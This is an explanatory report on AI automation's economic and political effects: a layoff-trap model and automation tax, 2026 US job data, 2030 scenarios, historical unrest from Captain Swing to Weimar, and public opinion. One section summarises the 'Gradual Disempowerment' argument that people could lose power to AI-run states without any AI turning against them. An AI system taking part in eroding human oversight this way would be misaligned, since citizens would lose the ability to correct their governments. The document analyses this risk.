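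If AI only becomes cheaper, the amount of automation that firms choose individually and the amount that would be best for them jointly rise equally, so the excess automation usually stays the same. But if AI also produces more per task than a person, a firm can take customers from its rivals by automating faster. All the firms try this, so their market shares end up where they started, but they have automated more than before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. The correct tax is then higher than 27.

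### Why most remedies fail in the model

A remedy reduces the excess only if it changes what a firm gains or loses from one more replacement. A universal basic income does not change this. If it raises each firm's sales by 5, the firm receives the 5 whether or not it replaces the worker, and replacement still adds 17. By making the industry more profitable, a basic income could attract new firms, which would leave each firm with a smaller share of the lost demand. A tax on profits also fails, because a firm still gains from replacing the worker after paying the tax. At a rate of 30%, the gain falls from 17 to 11.9.

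Retraining and wage insurance reduce the excess by raising the income that displaced workers recover. If workers recover 70 instead of 40, lost demand falls from 30 to 15, and the ten firms together gain 5 from a replacement that used to cost them 10. But the gain to the firm that replaces the worker also rises, from 17 to 18.5, so retraining makes automation less harmful without slowing it down. Some excess remains until workers recover their whole income.

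Giving workers shares in their firms restores only some of the lost demand, because workers spend just half of the profits they receive in the industry. Even if workers received all the profits, a firm would act as though it bore about 5.5 of the 30 in lost demand, far less than the 20 it saves. Firms also would not share profits voluntarily, since each would give up the full amount and get back only a small part in extra sales.

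Bargaining is difficult because most of the loss falls on firms outside the bargain. A worker can demand severance pay from their employer, but not compensation for the nine other firms. Seven of the ten firms could agree to hold back, since each time one of them automated, it would save 20 while the seven together would lose 21 in demand. But each would still gain 17 by breaking the agreement, and the others could not easily see how much it had automated or make it reverse the change.

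Only the automation tax removes all the excess automation. Its revenue can also pay for retraining, and the rate can then fall as displaced workers recover more of their income. If they recovered 70, the right rate would be 13.5. A tax authority would need to know how much each firm automates, which it might learn from payroll and purchasing records.

These results concern only the pace of automation. A basic income that doesn't slow automation may still keep displaced workers out of poverty, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see it as a complement to the tax.

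### How well the assumptions hold

The trap arises only if displaced workers end up with less to spend. If new tasks gave them better-paid jobs, each replacement would add to demand, and firms would automate too little because most of the benefit would go to their rivals. The right correction would then be a subsidy for automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States between 1947 and 1987 but replaced only about half of the automated work in the following thirty years. Studies of earlier layoffs also found large and lasting losses of earnings, so it is reasonable to assume that displaced workers will have less to spend for at least the first years after a wave of displacement.

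Falling wages could slow automation by making workers cheaper to keep. But in the example, the wage would have to fall from 100 to about 82 before a firm stopped replacing workers, and those who kept their jobs would then earn barely more than the machine costs.

Lower prices are a more serious problem for the model. In its basic version, a firm produces as much after automating as before, and the price falls until customers buy everything. The displaced worker buys less, but everyone else gets more for the same money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that they understate the benefits when AI raises output, and they do not claim that better AI makes society poorer overall. The model includes only wages and profits, not the gain to customers, so its "deadweight loss" is a loss to the industry's owners and workers but not necessarily to society. That loss becomes a loss to society if firms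 respond to weak sales by cutting output and more jobs instead of prices, as many do in a recession.

Owners also spend money, but in the example, even spending the entire saving of 20 on the industry's product would not replace the 30 that workers no longer spend. With the table's values, the lost demand is only half of the saving, so owners could close the gap by spending half of their profits in the industry. Owners who invest instead, for example in data centres, create jobs elsewhere that a model of one industry does not include.

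Government spending can fill the gap in demand if it rises as workers lose their income. A fixed amount of extra spending works like a basic income and doesn't change each firm's incentive to replace workers.

Exporters depend less on their own workers as customers. If workers spent only 5% of their income on the product, replacing one would reduce demand by 3 instead of 30, and the ten firms together would gain 17. The rest of the loss would fall on the shops and landlords that the worker used to pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry therefore understates the problem. This also means that China's many export industries can automate profitably while the harm appears elsewhere in the economy.

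The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured its size. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not reached the scale at which the trap would become visible, and they say the sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs. The American evidence does not show this so far. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), output in the main white-collar sectors kept growing while their employment fell 1.9% from its peak in November 2022. These sectors were clearly not running out of customers, although output figures do not show whether their profits fell.

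### Dismissals in the United States

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 from 4.6% a year earlier, which was a four-year high according to the Washington Examiner's *Rising unemployment puts threat of AI competition in stark relief* (2026). Mass displacement would normally raise the rate, but the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and counts a law graduate working in a bar as employed. The number of jobs suggests a weaker labor market. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

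Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers dismiss more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that had little to do with AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, suggests that some companies cut jobs to free up cash for AI investment or because they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, adds that the bank has not shown how it arrives at the number.

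The monthly figures are another reason for caution. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. The count probably depends heavily on how companies explain their cuts, since AI models did not get worse over the summer.

Lichtenberg also reports two broader estimates by Goldman. In June, the bank estimated that AI was eliminating a net of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. By December, it estimated that construction work related to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Subtracting the layoffs from the construction jobs would not give a valid net gain, because the layoff figure is a count of announcements and the construction figure is a departure from a trend. The construction jobs also end when the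 data centres are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can work as electricians.

Dismissal seems to hurt workers aged 35 and over most, and displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In the layoff trap, a longer search means that workers recover less of their income and cut their spending more.

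### Jobs that employers never advertise

Reduced hiring may matter more than dismissals. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) compares the actual 31.9 million jobs with the about 33.4 million there would have been if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. It attributes the gap to employers not hiring workers, rather than laying them off.

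The size of the estimated job shortfall depends on the baseline. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, uses only the years 2015 to 2019, when employment in a similar group of sectors grew by 1.9% a year. That trend implies a shortfall of about 3 million jobs. The longer baseline includes the recession of 2008–09, which makes expected growth slower and the shortfall smaller, though the two calculations may not cover exactly the same sectors. It is hard to say which period better represents normal growth.

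The unemployment rate can also stay low while a large group of people lose the careers they had prepared for. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 between April 2023 and late 2026, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Many people who would have worked in an office probably do other work instead, some of them for less money.

AI is only one possible cause of the shortfall. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. Their evidence on entry-level jobs points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the wider economy hardly changed.

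### Young workers and the question of cause

The strongest evidence that AI affects employment concerns young people in exposed occupations, where AI can do many of the tasks. SIEPR describes research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who used payroll records to follow workers of different ages in the same occupations. They found that employment of young software developers and customer service representatives fell after late 2022, while that of their older colleagues held steady or grew. According to Faisal, an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below its expected level.

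Comparing age groups within an occupation rules out the explanation that the whole occupation was shrinking, but not causes that affect beginners more than others. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two studies found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between those two events. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, because they learn more slowly away from their colleagues. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted for such influences, the decline became noticeable only in 2024. The later date makes AI a more plausible cause, since the models of 2022 could not have replaced many people.

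Broader comparisons show little effect of AI on employment. Between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Only 5% of firms in a Census Bureau survey reported that AI had affected their employment, and increases were as common as decreases. A large Danish study found that AI changed people's tasks but not their employment, hours or pay. Another study found that firms grew by 10% in the two years after adopting AI, but AI may not have caused the growth, since growing firms can more easily afford it.

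Together, these findings are more consistent with a real but limited effect on beginners than with a general loss of jobs. Peter McCrory of Anthropic similarly argued in July that AI had not materially raised US unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). But the effect may be spreading. Goldman's analysts described it in August as limited to a narrow set of industries, but the bank wrote in a late October memo that it was reaching finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

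None of these measures covers China. Layoff counts like Goldman's rely on companies publicly explaining their cuts, and the research on young workers relies on detailed payroll records. China publishes unemployment rates for its cities and for young people, but neither separates the effect of AI from that of a weak property market or a growing number of graduates. Applying the American results to China would be unwise, because far more people there work in factories and the government promotes the use of AI. If the two countries ever negotiate over the pace of automation, they will start with much less evidence about its effects on Chinese workers than on American ones.

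### Forecasts to 2030

In a paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, McCrory and colleagues work out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy. They separate the 62% of workers in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, from everyone else. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, some workers in cognitive occupations have to find other kinds of jobs. Unemployment rises if their employers let them go faster than employers elsewhere in the economy hire them.

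In mid-2026, by the paper's estimate, AI could be used for 14% of the economy's tasks and people used it in 10% of those cases. The scenarios differ in what happens next:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Actual use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of this use that replaces a worker's effort | 50% | 75% | 90% |
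| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The scenarios also assume that changing occupation becomes harder as disruption grows. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The three diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the low unemployment of late 2026 is compatible with all of them.

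A government that watched only the unemployment rate could also miss a large fall in pay. The model assumes that wages for cognitive work adjust at a moderate speed. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would reach 15.2% if those wages hardly moved. If they adjusted immediately, unemployment would be only 3.1%, but cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI.

The lowest assumption about AI's abilities looks doubtful. Korinek and colleagues based their range for 2030 on ratings published in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own. METR has since estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Slow adoption is easier to believe. Lichtenberg reports that 25% of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, although that was 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

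The layoff trap cannot occur in these scenarios, because the model leaves out how lost income reduces demand and causes further layoffs. But the model covers more than the trap's single industry, so it can show gains for workers elsewhere. In the extreme scenario, the total pay of cognitive workers is 31% lower than it would have been without AI, but other workers gain nearly as much because their labour becomes scarce. Total wage income hardly changes, so consumer spending would not have to collapse. This result depends on how quickly the economy can build data centres and other capital. If that is slow, the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. The result also depends on AI not taking over physical work, since the model includes no rapid progress in robotics.

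The economists who reviewed a draft of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* disagreed about its scenarios. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. The public's expectations fall in the middle. When the researchers fed answers from a survey of US adults into the model, the median result was an unemployment rate of 4.6%.

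Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that unemployment could reach 20%, well above even his own company's extreme scenario. The consultancy McKinsey expects slower change. Its report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, or between 6 and 16 million depending on how fast employers automate. Only one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, and about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Millions of people could therefore be unemployed for a long time even if the economy creates more jobs than it loses, which the report considers possible.

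### What rivalry between states adds

Firms would automate to cut wage costs even if the United States and China were close allies. Rivalry between the two speeds this up by making AI cheaper and more capable sooner. It also gives governments reasons to encourage automation and avoid restraining it.

Subsidies for chips, electricity or software reduce what a firm pays for AI. In the worked example, a subsidy of 5 per replacement raises the firm's gain from 17 to 22. The firm would then replace a worker even if the AI cost slightly more than the wage. Tax systems can unintentionally have a similar effect, since employers usually pay social security contributions on wages but not on software.

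Government adoption targets can also speed up displacement. In August 2025, China's State Council published the AI Plus plan, which set targets for the penetration rate of AI agents and smart devices of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Officials who have to meet such targets may press firms to adopt AI before it is worth the cost and before workers can find other jobs. The United States has no equivalent target, and its firms mostly adopt AI when they expect to profit from it.

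Governments are also reluctant to burden their own firms. Suppose that five of the ten firms in the example are American, five are Chinese, and all sell in the same market. When an American firm replaces a worker, it saves 20, and the lost sales cost American firms 15 and Chinese firms 15. American firms are 5 better off as a group, so a government that cared only about their profits would allow the replacement, even though the ten firms together lose 10. China's government would reason the same way about Chinese firms. A government that gave equal weight to the worker's lost income of 60 would not allow the replacement, so the case for leaving automation unrestricted depends on giving much more weight to competitiveness than to workers.

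If a government taxed automation, some of it might move abroad. To limit this, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that countries coordinate their taxes or charge imports at the border, as some already do for carbon emissions. But many of the workers at risk serve local customers. An American hospital taxed for replacing its receptionists would not lose its patients to a hospital in China. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against taxing automation in export industries, but a weak one in hospitals, shops, local government and much of insurance, where a country could slow displacement without losing much of its competitive advantage.

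## When job loss leads to unrest or the fall of governments

Job loss has often changed how people vote and has sometimes led them to riot, but it has rarely brought down a state by itself. In Germany in the early 1930s, mass unemployment came just before Hitler took power, which is much of the reason people believe that job loss topples states. But unemployed Germans were more likely to vote for Hitler's opponents on the left than for him, and other countries with very high unemployment kept their systems of government.

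### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best-documented case of machines causing violence is the "Captain Swing" riots in rural England. The riots began among farm workers in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, but a horse-powered threshing machine allowed one worker to do the work of five.

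Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used farm surveys and newspaper advertisements to find out which of 9,674 parishes had the machines. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a known machine and 26.1% of parishes with one. This comparison alone does not prove the machines caused the riots, since farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already angry.

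Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to their labourers' mood. Before 1830, these parishes had been about as calm as the others. During the Swing riots, parishes that were all clay had roughly half as many incidents as parishes with no clay.

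From this difference, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with an average of 0.3 riots per parish. The figure probably overstates the effect of a single machine, because the records omit most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If the records include one machine in nine, each actual machine would have led to about 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

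The unrest would have been hard to predict from the unemployment rate. Where the machines had spread, unemployment was only about two percentage points higher in winter and no higher in summer. Many labourers still had work for part of the year but had lost the earnings that got them through the winter.

The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to factory towns as in the more distant half, probably because labourers could leave for other jobs. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed, and there was more unrest in parishes near the first riots than in distant ones.

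The riots did not bring down the British state. Army units ended them, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But a period of institutional reform followed, including the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote.

### Votes after import competition and robots

More recent shocks have mostly affected elections. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and many American factories closed. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compares parts of the United States where industries faced more of this competition with parts where they faced less. It isolates the import growth that came from China's rising capacity to export, because changes in American demand could have had political effects of their own.

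Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican to Congress rose by 13.2 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Moderate Democrats suffered most of the losses. In counties where non-Hispanic white residents were not a majority, liberal Democrats gained 21.5 points instead. Presidential elections shifted less, by about one point towards the Republican candidate by 2016.

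The 13.2-point and one-point estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than usual, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". Even a one-point shift can matter in a close election. They also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won three decisive states in 2016 if import competition had been half as large, assuming that imports affected the result only through local votes.

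Industrial robots had similar effects in Europe. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that similar people in the region held before the robots came, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country installed robots. An earlier version of the paper used robot adoption in other countries to separate the effect of the technology from that of local conditions.

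According to Bocconi University, where all three authors worked, support for the radical right was 3.5 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th. That is a large difference, because average support was about 5%. The difference remained after the authors controlled for opposition to immigration and fear of losing social status. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

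Robots may also have weakened unions, which give angry workers a way to bargain. In a 2025 study of 15 western European countries, Anelli and co-authors found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mainly because employment moved to industries with fewer union members. Strikes may then become rarer, but a government facing angry workers would also have fewer people to negotiate with.

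### Budget cuts and unrest

Government spending can matter more for unrest than the state of the economy. *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) uses counts, compiled from New York Times reports, of riots, demonstrations, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when government spending rose, 2.7 in years with cuts of more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 in years with cuts of 5% or more.

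A recession could cause both spending cuts and unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth and, for the years after 1970, unemployment, and still found a link. They also made a second estimate using only the part of each country's cuts that they could predict from its neighbours' earlier decisions. A cut of 2.5% of GDP was associated with 0.16 more incidents of unrest per 10 million people in the simple comparison and 1.7 more in the second estimate. Because the two estimates differ tenfold, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

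In the simple comparison, the predicted number of incidents rises more with large budget cuts than with a deep slump. If the economy shrinks by 10% instead of 2%, the predicted number per 10 million people rises from 0.11 to 0.27. If the government cuts spending by 10% of GDP instead of 1%, it rises from 0.11 to 0.72. Tax increases had no clear effect.

Most of the extra incidents were riots, demonstrations and general strikes. Assassinations and attempted coups contributed little, so the results are much stronger evidence about disorder than about collapse. The link appeared only in democracies. Autocracies may deter protest by force, but an American newspaper may also have missed some protests in closed countries. If few protests were reported in China, that would therefore be weak evidence that its workers had accepted AI.

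AI could put governments under pressure to make such cuts. Rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so tax revenue can fall when AI displaces workers, just as more people need help. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, the economy grows strongly while workers' share of income shrinks, so a government that still depended on taxing wages could face a deficit despite the growth.

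### How the Weimar Republic fell

Germany had 1.4 million unemployed in 1928 and 5.6 million in 1932. Over the same period, the Nazi share of the vote rose from just over 2% to 37.3%. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, responded to the slump by cutting public spending, limiting unemployment benefits and raising taxes, with the largest percentage increases for people on low incomes. He hoped that visible suffering would persuade other countries to ease Germany's debts from the First World War.

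*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) examined voting in about a thousand districts and a hundred cities at the four elections between 1930 and 1933. It found that the Nazis did better where spending cuts and tax increases were more severe, even after controlling for unemployment, wages and output. The result also held in comparisons of neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, which had similar economies but different budgets.

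*Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis* (Galofré Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each standard deviation of extra austerity raised the Nazi vote share by two to five percentage points. Cuts to health and housing had the most influence on votes. Places with deeper cuts also had higher death rates, and places with higher death rates often gave the Nazis more votes. The effect of austerity was substantial but only a small part of the Nazis' 35-point rise, so it was one cause among several.

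The unemployed turned mainly to the Communists. Most of the votes that the researchers link to austerity came from supporters of Brüning's own Centre Party. The researchers suggest that people just above the unemployed favoured the Nazis because they had more to lose from the cuts and taxes. If AI has a similar effect, employed office workers who fear for their position could change politics more than those who have already lost their jobs.

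Hardship made the Nazis the largest party, but to end the republic they also needed a weakened parliament and a president willing to give them power. By January 1933, chancellors had relied on emergency decrees for more than two years, and parliament had done little more than consent. Brüning's successor had eased the austerity, and the Nazi share of the vote had fallen to 33.1% in November 1932, but President Hindenburg still appointed Hitler chancellor that January.

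### High unemployment without collapse

The United States is the standard comparison. About a quarter of its workforce was unemployed in 1933, but Galofré-Vilà and colleagues note that its voters did not radicalise in a comparable way. Americans had voted President Hoover out in 1932, and his successor, Franklin Roosevelt, expanded relief and public works.

Unemployment in Greece and Spain exceeded 25% in 2013. Greece had general strikes, violent demonstrations and a neo-Nazi party in parliament, and voters removed several governments. In Spain, new parties broke up the two-party system. Both states kept functioning. In South Africa, where the official unemployment rate has mostly been above 30% since 2020, more than 300 people died in riots in July 2021 and the government sent in the army. Three years later, the ruling African National Congress lost its majority at an election and formed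 a coalition.

China's state enterprises shed more than 20 million workers in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In 2002 tens of thousands of them protested in the north-eastern cities of Liaoyang and Daqing, and the authorities jailed organisers while paying workers some of what they were owed. The Communist Party stayed in control, but many of the laid-off workers found new jobs in a fast-growing private sector. That might not happen again if private firms were automating at the same time.

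States can also collapse without mass unemployment. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 after decades of almost no official unemployment. These cases are too few and too different to yield a probability, but they contradict a simple rule that unemployment above a certain level brings down a state.

### What separates protest, lost elections and collapse

A fast shock gives people less time to retrain, move or retire. Caprettini and Voth contrast the threshing machines, which took away a main source of income from the largest group of workers in most counties, with the slow replacement of telephone operators and secretaries. But the machines had been spreading quickly since about 1810, twenty years before the riots. Anger can build for a long time before a bad harvest or news from abroad sets it off, so several calm years after a wave of automation would not show that the danger had passed.

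People can more easily see that they share a problem when job losses are concentrated. Autor and colleagues argue that the losses from Chinese imports became politically important because they fell on particular industries and regions. Villagers who had all lost their winter work could easily meet, agree on whom to blame and walk to the barn where the machine stood. If the same number of losses had been spread across the whole country, each person would have had fewer neighbours in the same position.

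England had an early welfare system, the Poor Laws, but it was under growing strain by 1830. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs, because they let society adopt the technology without some people losing too much. The studies of budget cuts support him indirectly, since they show that unrest tends to follow when governments take support away.

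These three influences help explain how much unrest there is, but whether a state survives it depends more on its institutions and on the people who control armed force. The British army obeyed its orders in 1830, and Greek and American voters could replace their governments without fighting. Collapse becomes likely when soldiers refuse orders, when the state can no longer pay them, or when leaders help an extremist into office. Mass unemployment can contribute to each of these, but only over time and through other people's decisions.

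### Inequality without mass unemployment

AI could make a country much more unequal even if nearly everyone still had a job. This happens in the extreme scenario if pay for cognitive work falls quickly enough. The threshing machine also raised landowners' profits and reduced labourers' share of the income from a harvest, because it produced the same grain with less labour. Ponticelli and Voth cite earlier research that found more unrest in countries with more unequal incomes, but such comparisons cannot easily separate the effects of inequality from those of unequal countries' other problems.

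People who lose out do not always ask for redistribution. Autor and colleagues discuss a theory by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini in which hardship can make people identify with their nation or ethnic group instead of their class, and so want more protection from foreign competition and less redistribution.

Early research on AI points in a similar direction. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026), 37.5% of respondents expected broadly negative economic effects, such as lower wages and fewer jobs. This group favoured taxing and regulating AI, but also restricting immigration. In another experiment, workers who watched videos of language models doing the main task of their occupation became more supportive of an automation tax and of regulation, but not of ordinary redistribution. A government that planned to calm people with payments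 alone might therefore misjudge what they wanted.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes how people could lose power without unrest or collapse. States serve their citizens partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in armies. This need gives citizens bargaining power, since they can strike, emigrate or refuse orders. If AI did most of their work, a state could live on revenue from AI companies and use machines to administer the country and keep order. Citizens would then lose that bargaining power, even if no law changed.

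This argument does not require an AI that turns against people or a sudden leap in its abilities. Each decision to replace a person with a machine may be sensible on its own. Rivalry between states speeds up the process, because a state that kept people in roles that machines perform better would fall behind. People might also be unable to correct the state through the economy or culture, where their influence would be shrinking as companies needed fewer workers and AI produced more of what people read and watch.

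A government with machines to police its streets would have less reason to make concessions to prevent unrest. This argument has some historical support. Ponticelli and Voth mention the view that Western elites extended the vote to reduce the threat of revolution, and the reforms after the Swing riots fit that view. Many states that get their revenue from oil instead of taxes also give their people little say in government.

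Norway is an important exception. It was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can survive after a state becomes less dependent on its citizens' taxes. Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work but receive a large share of public spending in rich democracies, partly because they vote. These examples weaken the argument without refuting it, since Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, pensioners live among millions of people who work, and there has never been a democracy whose state needed almost none of its people.

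The process could also take a long time, because machines would have to replace police officers, soldiers and many manual workers, and even in the extreme scenario, most cognitive jobs still exist in 2030. Meanwhile, citizens may use AI to organise, get legal advice or expose corruption. Rulers who do not need taxes may still pay for public services to keep the peace, as Kuwait's do, so people could live comfortably but have little political power.

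The argument is most convincing for countries without free elections. In China, people have few ways to influence the Communist Party besides their labour and the threat of unrest. If AI weakened both, the party might hold power more securely while people's own lives became less secure. The government would be far from collapse, but the lack of unrest would be poor evidence of how people were faring.

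### The political mood of 2026

AI is unpopular in the United States, but few voters have treated it as a priority. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, of the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an NBC poll in which 26% of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones. In a Pew Research Center survey published in March 2026, only 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, though he concedes that it played no part in the 2024 election and was missing from Gallup's list of the problems voters considered most important.

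He bases his forecast on how fast AI is improving. According to two studies he cites, the capabilities of the leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, he writes, the best models would be 250 times more capable by the election. He expects job losses, government surveillance and hackers' misuse of AI to affect voters personally and make the near absence of federal rules unsustainable. He also considers a full pause in development politically unsustainable.

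Some of this pressure has already reached legislatures. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, including some for moratoriums on new data centres, and members of Congress have called for a national moratorium. But unemployment is still low, and AI would have to affect many more people's jobs before job losses could dominate an election. A model that is 250 times better on some measure will not necessarily replace 250 times as many workers.

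*What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed four countries and found that 40% of white-collar workers were concerned that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier waves of automation mainly threatened people in routine manual work.

This worry may not lead people to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Among those who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. When offered a choice of petitions, 45% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the whole sample signed on the petition website.

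The other participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. The statements also brought opinions closer together, because each had the most effect on people who initially disagreed with it. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties, which look for issues that divide voters, have said so little about AI.

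*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) reports two experiments, with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace workers, and others read that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement lost more trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI.

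A survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries showed the same pattern. The Lifeboat Foundation's summary dates the survey to April and May 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* stresses that the effects appear even though AI has so far had only a limited impact on employment. Fear of losing jobs to AI can therefore damage trust before the jobs are lost, though an experiment in which people read a single text cannot show how long the damage lasts.

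These results seem to conflict with what happened after the rise in Chinese imports, when turnout and political donations increased in the hardest-hit places. Perhaps a general prediction of job loss makes people feel powerless, whereas a closed factory gives them a specific grievance and neighbours who share it. If so, surveys taken before any mass displacement may underestimate the backlash to it. Withdrawal from politics is also risky, since citizens who distrust democracy and don't take part in it are less likely to defend it.

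### From slower shocks to AI

The studies of threshing machines, imports and robots compare more exposed people or places with less exposed ones. They miss any effect that reached everyone equally, so they cannot measure how much a shock changed politics across a whole country. Their estimates also do not scale up reliably. If AI displaced ten times as many people as Chinese imports did, the shift towards conservative Republicans would not simply be ten times as large, because parties would change their programmes and governments would respond.

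AI might cause less unrest than these earlier shocks because its effects are harder to see. Employers have mostly cut back on hiring. A graduate who never gets an interview has no former colleagues to protest with and may not know that AI was the reason. Lost office jobs are also spread over many cities. Data centres give protesters a visible target, but they are often far from the offices where jobs were lost.

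Job loss from AI could also cause more unrest. Farm labourers near factory towns rioted less because they could find other work there, and displaced office workers would have fewer alternatives if AI were taking over many occupations at once. Some might still find manual work, but rapid progress in robotics would remove that option too. A displaced accountant may also have a mortgage that depends on a high salary, and has more political connections than a farm labourer had in 1830.

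The shift towards conservative Republicans did not become clear until 2010, nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization. If AI's effects on votes took as long to appear, governments would make most of their decisions about the AI race before voters had punished or rewarded them. If workers lost their jobs faster, the delay would be shorter, but governments would have less time to prepare relief.

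In the United States, mass job loss is much more likely to cause a backlash at the polls than political collapse, and that backlash could determine how the country competes in AI. Americans who lose their jobs can elect politicians who promise to slow AI down, an option Chinese workers do not have. If the government ignores job losses, angry voters may later push it into stricter limits, adopted hastily and with little regard for China.

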